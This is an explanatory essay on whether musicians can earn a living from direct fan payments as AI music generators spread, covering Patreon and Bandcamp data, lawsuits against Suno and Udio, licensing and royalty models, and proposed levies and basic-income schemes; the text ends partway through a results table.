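In *1,000 True Fans*, Kevin Kelly (2008), the founding executive editor of *Wired*, proposed a middle way between stardom and obscurity. He defined a true fan as someone who buys everything an artist releases and would drive 200 miles to a concert. If 1,000 such fans each spend a day's wages on the artist every year, which Kelly put at $100, the artist takes in $100,000 a year, or about $150,000 in today's money.

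Bandcamp, a site where musicians sell downloads, records and merchandise, passes on an average of 82% of sales to the artist, according to Music In Africa. If making and posting the goods costs $12 for every $100 of sales, the musician keeps $70.

If a solo musician with 1,000 fans also spends $10,000 a year on recording and equipment, she has $60,000 left before income tax. A self-employed American needs roughly that much to be as well off as an employee on the median wage of $49,500, because she pays both halves of the social security tax and buys her own health insurance. The media scholar David Karpf, in *The Hollow Core of Kevin Kelly's "Thousand True Fans" Theory*, criticises Kelly for leaving out these costs.

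For a group, the formula is:

Fans needed = (members × income per member + shared costs) ÷ (yearly spending per fan × share kept)

This table assumes that each member needs $60,000, that a quartet has shared costs of $20,000, and that musicians keep 70% of what fans spend:

| Yearly spending per fan | Solo artist | Quartet |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 5,000 fans | 18,600 fans |
| $50 | 2,000 fans | 7,400 fans |
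| $100 | 1,000 fans | 3,700 fans |
| $1,000 | 100 fans | 370 fans |

The last row is close to what the investor Li Jin proposes in *1,000 True Fans?* (2020), that creators should look for fewer fans who each pay more. Few people would spend $1,000 a year on one musician's albums. They might pay that much for lessons or a private concert, but those take the musician's time, so she can't offer them to many people.

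Direct payment favours solo artists, since a quartet's fans don't each spend four times as much as a solo singer's fans. A singer who replaces her three bandmates with AI-generated backing tracks needs 2,700 fewer fans to earn a full-time living.

### How much real fans spend

Kelly asked the American ambient musician Robert Rich to check the theory against his own accounts. Rich had about 600 true fans, who each spent $14 to $40 a year, or $8,400 to $24,000 in total. That was about 30% of his income. He also earned money from film licences, sound libraries and studio work for other musicians, and AI now threatens some of that income.

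Kelly's *The Case Against 1000 True Fans* (2008) reports that he got full figures from seven creators and partial figures from about two dozen. Very few lived entirely on direct sales to fans, and those who did sold expensive things such as paintings. The musician and computer scientist Jaron Lanier told him that he couldn't find a single musician who earned enough this way to raise a child and had built their career without help from a label, television or other old media.

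Paying musicians online has since become much easier. Jack Conte of Pomplamoose, the duo that lost money on its 2014 tour, co-founded Patreon in 2013. According to Patreon figures reported by Hypebot (2025), creators earn an average of $110 a year per paying member. That average covers all kinds of creators, but it suggests Kelly's $100 is realistic for fans who have already decided to pay. Most creators have far too few paying fans to earn a full-time living this way.

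### How many creators earn a living on Patreon

*"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato, 2025) analysed Patreon earnings for March 2018, 2021 and 2024. Among creators who earned more than $10 a month, the median in 2024 was between $42 and $72 a month, depending on the social network they used to reach their audience. About a third of creators hide their earnings, so the researchers estimated those from the number of paying members and other data.

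They found that earnings roughly follow a power law with an exponent of 2, which means that half as many creators earn above a given amount each time that amount doubles. If half of creators earn more than $50 a month, a quarter earn more than $100 and an eighth more than $200. The median American wage is $4,125 a month, or 82.5 times $50, so about 0.6% of creators would earn more than the median wage. The real share may be even lower, because very high earners are rarer on most networks than they would be under a power law.

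Many of these creators are hobbyists who never expected to live on their Patreon income, and most of the others also earn money elsewhere, so the 0.6% doesn't measure how often serious musicians fail. Musicians' earnings were less unequal than podcasters' or animators', though Strauss and colleagues suggest this may be because the biggest music stars don't use Patreon.

Patreon pays podcasters more than any other group. They earned over $629 million in 2025, according to Podcasting Today's *Patreon podcast earnings pass $629m as creator growth rises* (2026). These 47,000 podcasters averaged about $13,400 and 160 paid memberships each. Podcasters can give subscribers a new episode every week, but a musician who needs a year to make an album has to offer subscribers something else in the meantime.

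### Bandcamp, vinyl and crowdfunding

Bandcamp had paid artists and labels more than $1.5 billion by the end of 2025. That averages a little under $90 million a year since the site opened in 2008, enough to pay about 1,800 people worldwide the median American wage if they had no costs. Recent years have probably been above that average, but even twice that amount would support only a few thousand people.

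The money is also very unevenly divided. An analysis reposted by REDEF counted 17.4 million sales by about 706,000 artists in 2021, an average of about 25 each, and a tiny minority of artists earned most of the income. *Streaming's Uneven Tune* (Pilati, Houssard and Sacco, 2025) found the same pattern in a million Bandcamp sales. It also found that many artists ask very little or nothing for their music. This can bring in larger tips, but it may lead fans to think music is worth little.

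On certain Fridays, Bandcamp waives its commission, which is normally 15% on digital sales and 10% on physical goods. Artists and labels received $19 million from these days in 2025, and $161 million from 2020 to May 2026, according to Hypebot's *Bandcamp Friday is back!* (2026). Some fans probably wait for a Friday to buy what they would have bought anyway, so not all of this is extra income.

Physical formats let a fan spend much more on one album. The music critic Ted Gioia notes in *An Analysis of 47 Million Transactions Tells an Amazing Story* that even cassettes are popular again. But the musician has to pay for the stock first. Suppose she presses 300 vinyl records for £2,400 and sells them on Bandcamp at £25 each. She makes £4,350 after commission if she sells them all, but loses £150 if she sells only 100. To earn the British median wage of about £34,000 from vinyl alone, she would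 have to sell out eight such pressings a year.

Crowdfunding removes that risk because fans pay in advance. In a later revision of his essay, Kelly reports that the average successful Kickstarter project had 241 backers, and his totals imply that they paid about $100 each, or roughly $25,000 in total. These figures are old and cover all kinds of projects, from music to gadgets. Most of the money also goes into the project itself. In 2008, the singer Jill Sobule asked her fans for $75,000 to cover the cost of recording her album, which didn't include her living expenses.

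Nobody seems to have counted the musicians who live mainly on direct payments from fans. In a survey by the company Xposure Music, 13.3% of independent artists lived from music alone in 2025, up from 11% in 2023. Some of them live on concerts or other music work, so the share who live on direct payments must be smaller. The rise is too small to prove much, since different people may have answered each time, but the survey gives no sign that AI had reduced the number of artists living from music by 2025.

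### Which niches AI can enter

Playing a rare style of music gives musicians little protection from AI competition. Kelly reasoned that if one person in a million likes something, it has 7,000 potential fans worldwide, but anyone with an AI generator can sell to those fans too. On Suno's more expensive plan, a user can download 720 songs a year for $288 to $360, enough for 72 albums of ten songs. In a genre where musicians release 200 albums a year, one user could increase the supply by more than a third.

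AI generators can easily imitate slow, quiet music like Rich's. Someone who wants an hour of calm sound may not mind where it comes from. Fans who tell him after a concert that his music saved their life are much less likely to switch to AI music. Hypebot's *Fans Love the Music* (2026), an opinion piece, calls this bond between fan and artist the one thing no computer can manufacture. That may be too strong, since some people do get attached to invented characters. But fans who want another album by Rich can't get one from an AI that copies his style.

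Local scenes are also hard for AI to enter, because people go to them to meet each other as well as to hear music. But they are small. In a city of 200,000, a musician would need one in every 200 people to be a true fan to reach 1,000, so most local musicians also need to perform, teach or do other work.

A shared language can support far more musicians. Among the Brazilian musicians surveyed by de Rijk and Prey, 95% earned at least two thirds of their music income inside Brazil, which the researchers attribute to the size and cultural importance of the home market. But AI can also generate songs in Portuguese, so the language doesn't protect musicians from that competition. Musicians who sing in smaller languages may be better protected, because there are fewer recordings to train generators on and speakers often want to support their own artists. They also have fewer potential fans, though,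 and in a language with 500,000 speakers, a musician who needs 1,000 true fans has to win over one speaker in 500.

### Bandcamp's ban on AI music

On 13 January 2026 Bandcamp banned music generated "wholly or in substantial part" by AI. It also banned the use of AI to imitate other artists or their styles. In its announcement, quoted by the music technology site CDM, Bandcamp said it wanted musicians to be able to keep making music and fans to be confident that people made the music they find there.

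The second reason is commercial as well as moral. Bandcamp earns a commission when somebody buys an album, and buyers who suspect that an album is AI-generated may pay less for it. The ban is therefore most useful to musicians in rare styles, whose customers often buy from artists they have never heard of, and less useful to a singer whose fans already know her.

Bandcamp's ban on AI music is hard to enforce. Bandcamp asks listeners to report music that seems to rely heavily on AI, according to MusicRadar (2026), and Side-Line's *Bandcamp bans AI music uploads with new generative AI policy* calls this "community policing by suspicion". Listening tests suggest that people are poor at telling AI music from human music, so they will miss many generated albums and report some honest musicians, perhaps especially those who make electronic music. The rule also doesn't define how much AI counts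 as "substantial", so a songwriter who uses a generated choir on one chorus can't be sure whether her song is allowed.

The ban on imitation is easier to justify to fans because a fake album could take money meant for a particular artist. The law firm CMS notes that the ban fits the position of others in the music industry, such as Jorja Smith's label, which demanded royalties from a hit that allegedly used her voice.

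Musicians who rely on Bandcamp also depend on the company doing well. *New Bandcamp Layoffs* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Bandcamp laid off more engineers in the summer of 2026 and that some artists began looking for alternatives. A musician who keeps her own list of fans' email addresses can move to another shop more easily.

### Finding fans and keeping them

Kelly believed that the internet would bring small audiences to obscure artists, since the least popular song is only one click away from the most popular. Karpf replies that as platforms grow, their algorithms send people towards hits. The Patreon data fit Karpf's view. Among creators who found their audience on Instagram, earnings became much more concentrated between 2021 and 2024, although a change in who joined Patreon could also explain this.

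AI music adds to the competition for attention. SubmitHub, a service through which musicians pay to send songs to playlist editors and bloggers, plans to block tracks it considers at least 85% likely to be AI-generated. It expects to lose 10% of its revenue as a result, according to Hypebot's *SubmitHub Will Give Up 10% of Its Revenue* (2026). If people who submit AI music pay about as much per song as everyone else, roughly one submission in ten has been AI music competing with human musicians for an editor's time.

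Even an established musician needs new fans, because old ones leave. If a fifth of her paying fans stop each year, she must find 200 new ones a year to keep 1,000 fans. The number she can keep equals the number she gains each year divided by the share who leave. If AI music made her half as easy to discover, so that she gained only 100 a year, her audience would shrink to about 750 after three years and eventually to 500. She might not notice the cause, since her existing fans would leave at the same rate as before.

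Rich was already gaining only enough new fans to replace the ones he lost. He also says he owes his following to the record labels that promoted him before the internet, and that without them he would probably have kept his day job. Musicians may therefore still need labels, radio or streaming to introduce them to the public, even if direct payment earns them more afterwards.

Looking after fans also takes time. Giving each of 1,000 fans 15 minutes a year takes 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. Rich sometimes spent half the day on email. In de Rijk and Prey's survey, a fifth of musicians spent more than an hour a day communicating with fans. Yet 84% had fewer than 10,000 followers on their most popular platform, so more than one follower in ten would have to pay for them to reach 1,000 paying fans there.

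Almost half of the musicians said online promotion and distribution took a lot of work but they enjoyed it, while 31% disliked it. AI could save them time by answering messages, but 89% don't automate their contact with fans. This is sensible, because a fan who pays to know a musician may feel cheated if a program writes the replies.

### Fans who make their own songs

The fans who spend most on music are also unusually likely to use AI generators. MIDiA Research's *AI music creators* found that people who make music with generative AI are four times as likely as the average consumer to buy merchandise, and one and a half times as likely to have a music subscription. MIDiA regards making music, like learning a favourite guitar riff, as the ultimate form of fandom, and warns the industry not to treat all these users as spammers.

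This doesn't show whether AI makes people spend more or less on musicians, because keen fans may be the first to try any new music product. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after they start generating songs and compare them with similar fans who don't.

Spending on AI music tools could easily compete with spending on memberships that support musicians. Suno's cheaper plan costs $96 to $120 a year, about as much as a typical Patreon membership. Suno already takes in about $300 million a year, more than three times what Bandcamp has paid out in an average year. If one in ten of Suno's 2 million subscribers gave up a $110 membership to pay for Suno, musicians would lose $22 million a year, more than they and their labels received from all the Bandcamp Fridays of 2025. Musicians would gain the same amount if making songs led as many people to take out a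 membership.

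## What AI companies pay for music and who receives it

Some of what people spend on AI music could go to musicians, because the generators are trained on recordings that somebody owns. Several record companies now license music to Suno and Udio, but they keep the terms secret, and the money goes first to the recordings' owners. The sums also look small. If Suno paid 70% of its current revenue to American musicians, each would get about $1,240 a year.

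### How copyright could turn training into income

An AI company may need the owner's permission to copy a song for training a model. If it does, the owner can charge a fee, and how much of it goes to the people who made the music depends on their contracts. A musician gets nothing if the law lets the company train without permission, or if her contract gives her no share of the fee.

She also has to know that the company used her music. Suno has told a court that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, according to NPR. Alex Reisner, a journalist at The Atlantic who runs a search tool for AI training datasets, says many artists are still surprised to find their work in them.

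### The American lawsuits

In June 2024 the three major record companies sued Suno and Udio for copying their recordings without permission. They have since taken different paths:

| Record company | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Two lawsuits pending | Settled in October 2025, with a licence |
| Warner | Settled in November 2025, with a licence | Settled in November 2025, with a licence |
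| Sony | Two lawsuits pending | Two lawsuits pending |

*Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026), published by PayAuthors, a site that tracks copyright cases against AI companies, summarises what Suno told the court in October. Suno admits that it built its models by training a program on millions of recordings, and that it used downloading software to take audio from YouTube. Its main defence is fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, how different the new use is from the original and whether it harms the market for the original.

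The record companies argue that AI music harms this market by diluting it, even if no AI track copies a particular song. They cite Deezer's finding that more than half of daily uploads are AI-generated. But such tracks earned only about 0.3% of Spotify's royalties in early 2026, which could help Suno. Universal and Sony can also argue that unpaid training costs them licence fees, because the Warner licence shows that AI companies will pay for music to train on.

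The first lawsuit named only 560 recordings, because Suno wouldn't say what it had trained on. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) explains that the labels later got access to the training data and asked to add 61,026 works. The judge refused in August 2026 and suggested a separate case, which the labels filed on 18 September over 60,202 recordings. They also accuse Suno of bypassing YouTube's copy protection, which could make it liable even if the training was fair use.

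US courts can usually award between $750 and $150,000 for each infringed work, with the highest amounts reserved for wilful infringement. If each of the 60,202 recordings counted as one work, damages against Suno would total between $45 million and $9 billion. The company was worth $5.4 billion in June, according to Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026), so it has a strong reason to settle if the case goes badly.

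No court has yet decided whether Suno's training was fair use. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno wants the second case to wait for a fair use ruling in the first. The motions that could decide the first case are due on 22 June 2027, so a ruling before the second half of 2027 is unlikely.

The number of lawsuits is growing. Sony sued Udio again in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*), and owners of rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's tracks sued Suno in the autumn (Chen, 2026, *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*). More than 1,800 independent artists support class actions against Suno and Udio. The class actions could matter more to ordinary musicians than the record companies' cases, because independent artists who own their recordings wouldn't have to share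 any money they receive with a label.

### GEMA's win in Germany

At the end of July 2026 the Munich Regional Court ruled against Suno in a case brought by GEMA, the German collecting society. Green (2026) explains in *Humans 1, AI 0* that GEMA used prompts to make Suno reproduce well-known songs, such as Alphaville's "Forever Young" and Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5". Suno said its model had only learned patterns, but the court disagreed. European law allows temporary copies for analysing data, and the court held that this exception doesn't cover a model that memorises songs. Suno had trained the model in the United States, but European law still applied because it offered the tool in Germany.

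Suno must now disclose what it earned from the infringement and pay damages. It says the court misunderstood its technology, and it is considering an appeal. GEMA's chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, says the ruling means that AI companies must buy licences. He may be overstating its reach, because GEMA's evidence was that Suno's model could reproduce particular songs. A company whose model never did so might have a better defence.

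Any damages would go to GEMA, which represents songwriters, composers and publishers. The singers and players on the recordings would get nothing from this case unless they also wrote the songs.

### What is known about the licences

Universal and Warner themselves announced their deals with AI companies but didn't publish the prices. Warner called its agreement with Suno "a victory for the creative community".

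Suno launched its first licensed models, called v6, in September 2026. It developed them with Warner, the music company BMG and Believe, a French company that distributes many independent artists. Suno also agreed to retire its older models as part of the Warner settlement, according to Constantin.

Universal and Sony say Suno's new models still infringe their copyright, alleging that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, says the company trained v6 from scratch on licensed music, user data and "the accumulation of all the learnings that have gone into it". That vague description leaves room for dispute about what Suno carried over from its older models.

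Artists can refuse some uses of their music more easily than others. Universal lets its artists choose whether AI companies may train on their recordings, according to NPR. Boisvert (2026) notes in *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* that Warner and Suno haven't said whether Warner's artists can refuse training, or how many songs the licence covers. The two companies do promise to ask an artist before letting users alter that artist's songs.

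Udio plans a similar app called Starstruck, in which users pick an artist and a recording and make a cover or remix. The rights holders will reportedly own the results. A popular singer who agrees to this could earn money each time fans use her songs. A guitarist who played on the original recording for a fee normally has no say in that decision.

### The musicians' union sues the record companies

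The American Federation of Musicians, the union for instrumentalists in the United States and Canada, wants record companies to share the money they get from AI companies with session players. In June 2026 it sued Universal over its deal with Udio and Warner over its deals with Udio and Suno, according to Complete Music Update's *US musicians’ union sues Universal and Warner over AI deals* (2026).

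In its *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026), the American Federation of Musicians bases its argument on a "new use" clause in its contract with the record companies. Versions of this clause go back to the 1940s. If a company uses a recording made since 1954 for a purpose the contract doesn't cover, it must tell the union which recording it is and who played on it, and pay the players what they would have earned if they had originally recorded the music for that purpose. If a label licenses a song to a film, for example, the players get what a film session would have paid. For some uses, such as video games, they get a percentage of the licence fee instead.

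The union says AI training is a new use. It alleges that Universal and Warner received significant sums for past copying and future licences, paid the players nothing and refused to say which recordings they had licensed. It doesn't name a sum, and it makes most of its claims about the settlements "on information and belief", meaning it hasn't seen the contracts.

Even if the union wins, the court will have to decide how much each player should get, because the complaint cites no union rate for the use of recordings as training data. If the licences cover 5,000 union recordings with eight players each, paying every player one $500 session fee per recording would cost the companies $20 million. A guitarist who had played on 100 of these recordings would get $50,000. If the players instead shared 5% of a $50 million licence fee, he would get $6,250. The $50,000 would be a one-time payment equal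 to a year's median wage.

The contract also covers arrangers, orchestrators and copyists, but not singers, so a choir that sang on one of these recordings would gain nothing from this lawsuit.

### How far Suno's revenue would go

Suno takes in about $300 million a year. The table shows what musicians would receive if Suno divided part of this equally among them. The 70% royalty is about what a streaming service pays, and probably more than Suno could afford on top of its computing costs. The 20% royalty is an arbitrary lower figure. The union has 70,000 members, according to the Miami Herald's *Musicians shortchanged by AI deals with labels, lawsuit alleges*.

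| | 20% royalty | 70% royalty |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid out | $60 million | $210 million |
| For each of 169,800 American musicians and singers | $353 | $1,237 |
| For each of the union's 70,000 members | $857 | $3,000 |
| Full livings at the US median wage of $49,500 | 1,212 | 4,242 |

These figures overstate what American musicians would receive, because they assume that no money goes to record companies, publishers or anyone in other countries. Even so, the highest payment per American musician is 2.5% of the median wage. To pay every American musician the median wage from a 70% royalty, Suno would need to bring in $12 billion a year, which is 40 times its current revenue and more than a third of global recorded music revenue.

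Suno would also be unlikely to pay everyone equally. If the money were as concentrated as streaming is in Britain, where 0.4% of artists get more than 60% of streams, the other 99.6% of American musicians would get about $500 each.

The $1,237 is worth about £910. If the invented British musician's commissions fell by 28%, as sales did for human artists on the stock-image marketplace, she would lose £4,480, and the £910 would replace a fifth of that. If AI took 57% of her commissions, the £910 would replace only a tenth of her loss. Licence fees will grow if Suno grows, but some of Suno's growth may come from customers who stop hiring composers.

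### Paying for influence on the output

It seems fair to pay more for music that influences many AI tracks than for music that influences none. *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) works out how companies could do this and tests whether anyone can measure influence well enough.

In their model, an AI company offers each owner of a catalogue a fixed fee plus a royalty:

Payment = fixed fee + royalty rate × measured influence × the company's revenue

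A catalogue's true influence is how much the AI's output would change if the company had trained without it. Measuring this means retraining the model without each catalogue in turn, which is far too expensive for a large model, so the company has to estimate it. Zhang and colleagues call the quality of that estimate its "informativeness". It is the slope of a line that predicts true influence from estimated influence, and it normally runs from 0 for a useless estimate to 1 for a perfect one.

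A poor estimate makes royalties rise and fall for no good reason, which is hard on musicians who need a steady income. The recommended royalty rate is therefore:

Royalty rate = informativeness ÷ the musician's aversion to risk

The rate ranges from 0 to 1. For a musician with a risk aversion of 2, the rate is 0.5 if the estimate is perfect. If the estimate's informativeness is 0.05, the rate is only 0.025, so nearly all her money should come from the fixed fee.

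Zhang and colleagues tested current estimates of how much each artist's music influences what an AI model generates. They trained an open music generator, Stable Audio Open, on the catalogues of 22 artists, then trained it 22 more times, leaving out a different artist each time. They compared the true effect of each omission on 200 generated tracks with estimates from two common methods. The methods ranked influence about equally well, but their numbers differed by a factor of about 1,000, so an artist's royalty would depend heavily on which method the company chose. At most one of the 22 catalogues had an estimate precise enough for royalties to work better than a fixed fee. In a second test, on written melodies and harmonies by 100 artists, none did.

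Suno's models are much larger and are trained on millions of songs, which probably makes one artist's influence even harder to measure. Fixed fees are therefore more practical for almost everyone for now, but they don't rise automatically when the AI company earns more.

In the model, a company that cares only about profit pays no royalty and offers a fee just large enough to make the owner sign. If a composer could earn £10,000 a year by refusing, the company has to offer her that much. If AI competition later reduces what she could earn on her own to £4,000, the company can offer £4,000 when the licence comes up for renewal. Musicians who negotiate alone would get less as AI replaced more of their work, which is a strong reason to bargain through a union or collecting society.

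### How paying for training data can increase displacement

A platform that pays people for training data may sell less of their work than one that doesn't. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model of a marketplace that sells both human work and the output of AI trained on it, as the stock-photo site Shutterstock does.

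The marketplace has two human creators, one better than the other. Buyers have different tastes, and the AI can match each buyer's taste exactly, while a human-made work usually can't. The platform sets one price for human work and another for AI output. Creators receive a share of their own sales, and if their income doesn't cover their costs, they leave and withdraw their training data.

If the platform doesn't pay for training data, the weaker creator stays only if her work sells. The platform needs her data, so it keeps the price of human work low enough for her to go on selling. If the platform does pay, her share of the AI revenue covers her costs, and she stays even if nobody buys her work. The platform can then raise the price of human work and move buyers to AI output, which earns it more money.

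The table applies the model's formulas to the values in Luo and colleagues' illustration, in which creators get 30% of revenue. Prices are scaled so that a human-made work costs £10 before AI arrives, and there are 1,000 possible buyers.

| | Before AI | AI, unpaid training | AI, paid training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of human work | £10.00 | £12.77 | £22.73 |
| Price of AI output | – | £20.00 | £20.00 |
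| Buyers of the weaker creator's work | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Buyers of the better creator's work | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Buyers of AI output | – | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income | £375 | £188 | £2,775 |
| Better creator's income | £1,275 | £1,336 | £3,286 |

The AI's quality and cost are the same in both cases, so the price of human work causes all of the extra displacement. But both creators earn far more when the platform pays them, even though they sell less. For a musician who needs to pay rent, that is better than keeping her customers and earning £188.

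Real musicians are unlikely to do as well as the two creators in the model, who share 30% of all AI revenue. In a music library with 5,000 composers, each would get a tiny part of that share. The library could also lose any one composer without harming its AI, so it would have little reason to protect that composer's sales, even if it didn't pay for training.

The result also depends on creators being able to withdraw their data. A library whose contract gives it permanent training rights doesn't need to keep composers happy in either case. The effect is also weaker when getting the right music from the AI takes a lot of work, as it still does for a film score. The model fits production music best. Suno doesn't sell human recordings, so it can't raise their price.

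Luo and colleagues leave open whether payments for training data would keep people making new work. A composer with no buyers might collect her share for old tracks and still leave the profession for another job.

### Bonuses that keep people making music

Platforms could also pay people to keep making work without AI, but they often can't tell which works are AI-generated. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) proposes a bonus for every work that earns more than a set amount, whether or not it was made with AI.

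This can favour human work because AI output tends to cluster in some styles, leaving others neglected. Suppose a musician could spend £100 making a song in a neglected style, and it would earn £80. She could instead generate a track with AI for nothing, but its style would be partly random and it would earn £20 on average. Without a bonus, she would lose £20 on her own song, so she generates a track instead.

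Now the platform pays a £50 bonus for any track that earns at least £70, as one in ten AI-generated tracks does. Her own song brings in £80 plus the £50 bonus, a profit of £30 after costs. An AI-generated track brings in £20 plus a one-in-ten chance of the bonus, or £25 on average, so she is now better off writing the song. In Chaimanowong's model, the platform can gain too, because listeners with neglected tastes use it more. The bonus allows more human work without eliminating AI output.

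In the model, each person makes only one work, which is unrealistic for music. In the Chicago researchers' Spotify data, about 7% of AI-generated tracks reached 1,000 plays in five months, compared with about 32% of human-made tracks. At 50 cents a song, 100 AI-generated tracks cost $50. If tracks earned a bonus at 1,000 plays, about seven of the 100 would qualify, so a bonus above about $7 per track would cover the $50 and encourage people to upload more.

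A higher threshold would help deter mass uploads. Only one AI-generated track in 1,000 reached 100,000 plays, so an uploader would spend about $500 for each bonus at that threshold. But only one human-made track in 100 reached it, so the bonus would go mostly to musicians who already have an audience. A platform that set a lower threshold to help newcomers would need another way to limit mass uploads, such as charging a fee per track or checking who is uploading.

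### Who receives licence money and who doesn't

Suppose Suno paid $210 million a year for 10 million recordings at the same rate of $21 each. A record company with a million recordings would receive $21 million, and a newcomer with five songs would receive $105. In practice, owners of large catalogues would do even better, because they can afford lawyers and negotiate for all their recordings at once.

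Featured artists get a share if their label passes one on, and songwriters can be paid through their publishers or collecting societies. Independent artists depend on class actions and on whether their distributor has a deal. Session players who took a one-time fee depend on the union's lawsuit, and backing singers would need a similar claim of their own.

Newcomers are in a particularly weak position because AI companies pay for recordings that already exist. A musician who starts next year has nothing to license but has to compete with a generator trained on earlier musicians' recordings. Private teachers and wedding bands may have no recordings, in which case they would receive nothing from even a generous licence.

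## Levies and public income for musicians

Levies and public income schemes can pay musicians who have no recordings to license, such as newcomers and private teachers. The best evidence comes from Ireland, where payments of €325 a week gave artists more time for their art and improved their well-being. But the share who said they could live from art alone rose by only about nine percentage points. Levies on AI companies would raise too little to replace the incomes of many musicians who lose their living. A proposed American charge on streaming subscriptions could raise billions, but Congress hasn't passed it.

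### The recording ban of 1942–44

In 1942 the American Federation of Musicians stopped its members from making records. Many of them had lost jobs in cinemas and on radio to recorded sound, and copyright law gave players no rights in their recordings. The Music Performance Trust Fund (2022), which grew out of this dispute, recounts how the record companies relied on stockpiled recordings and tried to record in Cuba and Mexico. Decca gave in first, in September 1943, and agreed to pay 2.5% of its gross sales into a union fund. RCA Victor and Columbia held out for another year because their parent companies owned radio networks and feared having to pay a similar royalty there.

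The royalty brought in $4.5 million from 1943 to 1947. The union divided the money among its local branches by membership, and the branches hired musicians to play free public concerts. The union had well over 100,000 members, so this came to less than $45 per member over the whole period.

In 1947 Congress banned most payments from employers to unions, which made the fund illegal. After a second strike, in 1948, the two sides agreed on an independent trust fund that they would oversee together. According to AFM Local 655's *A Brief History of the Music Performance Fund*, the new fund received $270,000 in its first year. In 2004 it sponsored 11,000 performances and paid musicians $10 million, or about $900 per performance. The $10 million would have paid 300 people the American median wage of the time, about $33,000.

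The fund paid for single concerts, whereas cinemas and radio stations had employed musicians every week. The royalty also gave employers no reason to rehire musicians, because it was only about a cent on a 50-cent record, which left records far cheaper than a band. The ban did more for employment while it lasted, because radio stations that couldn't get new records hired more live musicians.

A strike like this would be much weaker today. In 1942 record companies needed people to make new records, and even then they got around the ban by recording singers, who weren't in the union. Advertisers and labels can now generate music during a strike, so campaigners mostly want governments to impose the payment.

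### Levies on AI music

Since 1965 Germany has charged makers of recording equipment a levy, because nobody could trace every copy that people made at home. The legal scholar Martin Senftleben suggested a similar levy on AI companies in *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023). They would pay for output that can replace human work, and collecting societies would put the money into funds that support human authors. Nobody would have to prove which songs had influenced which AI track.

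De Berardinis, Porcaro and colleagues (2025) object in *Towards Responsible AI Music* that generative AI relies on artists' work but the artists receive no payment. Some owners of recordings have since been paid through licences. A levy could also pay musicians who own no recordings.

French senators suggested in 2025 that the government could tax AI companies' French revenue if the companies failed to agree on payment with rights holders. As of late 2026, no large music market seems to have a levy on AI music in force.

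A 10% levy on Suno's yearly revenue of about $300 million would raise $30 million, enough to pay about 600 Americans the median wage. A one-cent levy on each generated song would raise about $26 million if users kept making 7 million songs a day. But most of those songs never competed with a musician's work, so a charge on downloads would be better targeted.

The low price of AI music limits how much a levy on it can raise. If an advertiser buys a one-month subscription for $10 instead of paying a composer $2,000, a 10% levy collects $1. A levy large enough to replace the composer's fee would be 200 times the subscription price and would amount to a ban. Users could also avoid the levy by running free models on their own computers.

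### The Living Wage for Musicians Act

U.S. Congress' *Living Wage for Musicians Act of 2025* (2025) would charge people who stream music, whether or not they listen to AI. Streaming services would add 50% to the price of each subscription, with a minimum of $4 and a maximum of $10 a month, and hand over 10% of their other streaming revenue, such as advertising. A non-profit fund would bypass record companies and pay 90% of the money to featured artists, according to their streams, and 10% to session musicians and backing singers.

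At most a million streams a month would count for each recording. A hit with 50 million monthly streams would earn ten times as much from the fund as a song with 100,000, instead of 500 times. The cap applies to each recording rather than each artist, so a star with 200 popular songs could still collect on up to 200 million streams a month.

If Americans had 100 million subscriptions at $12 a month and nobody cancelled, the extra $6 a month would raise $7.2 billion a year. Session players and backing singers would get $720 million of that. Americans stream about 1.4 trillion songs a year, so featured artists would get nearly half a cent per stream on top of their present royalties, and more for songs below the cap. A singer with 5 million American streams a year would receive at least $23,000.

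Some subscribers would cancel at $18 a month. But each remaining subscriber would bring in $14.40 a month in royalties, up from about $8.40 now, so musicians and rights holders together would gain unless more than about 42% cancelled.

The bill would also keep the fund's money from going to AI-generated tracks, because it defines an artist as a human creator and excludes "fully generative artificial intelligence". It doesn't say how much a person has to contribute, so Telisha Jones, who writes Xania Monet's lyrics, might qualify.

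Representative Rashida Tlaib introduced the Living Wage for Musicians Act on 30 September 2025, and the House of Representatives sent it to its Judiciary Committee, according to U.S. Congress's official record. Detroit Metro Times' *Tlaib re-introduces the Living Wage for Musicians Act* names the bill's five co-sponsors. If the bill is not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Tlaib would have to introduce it a third time.

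### Ticket levies for small venues

British campaigners want a £1 levy on every arena and stadium ticket to support small concerts. A parliamentary committee backed the levy in May 2024, and the government endorsed it that November as a voluntary scheme. The government doesn't seem to have made it compulsory since. France has a compulsory 3.5% tax on tickets for popular music concerts, which helps fund its National Music Centre.

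If Britain sold 20 million such tickets a year, the levy would raise £20 million, about a quarter of what small venues lose on live music. If a third of that money reached performers, it would pay fewer than 200 of them a median wage. The levy could still help many more musicians indirectly by keeping open the venues where they start out.

### Ireland's basic income for artists

Ireland tested a regular payment to artists in an experiment described in *Basic Income for the Arts Impact Assessment (First year)* (Feldkircher and O'Donnell, 2024). More than 8,200 eligible people, including musicians and architects, applied in 2022. The government chose 2,000 of them at random to receive €325 a week and about 1,000 others as a control group, who received only €650 a year for completing surveys. Recipients could earn as much as they liked, but the payment was taxable and could reduce their welfare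 benefits.

Both groups answered the same questions every six months, and the researchers compared how much each group had changed. Recipients' weekly hours of work outside the arts fell from 8.4 to 6.4 in the first year, while the control group's rose from 9.6 to 10.3. The estimated effect is therefore a reduction of 2.7 hours a week (2.0 + 0.7).

These were the main effects after one year, for all the arts together:

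| Outcome | Effect of the payment |
|---|---|
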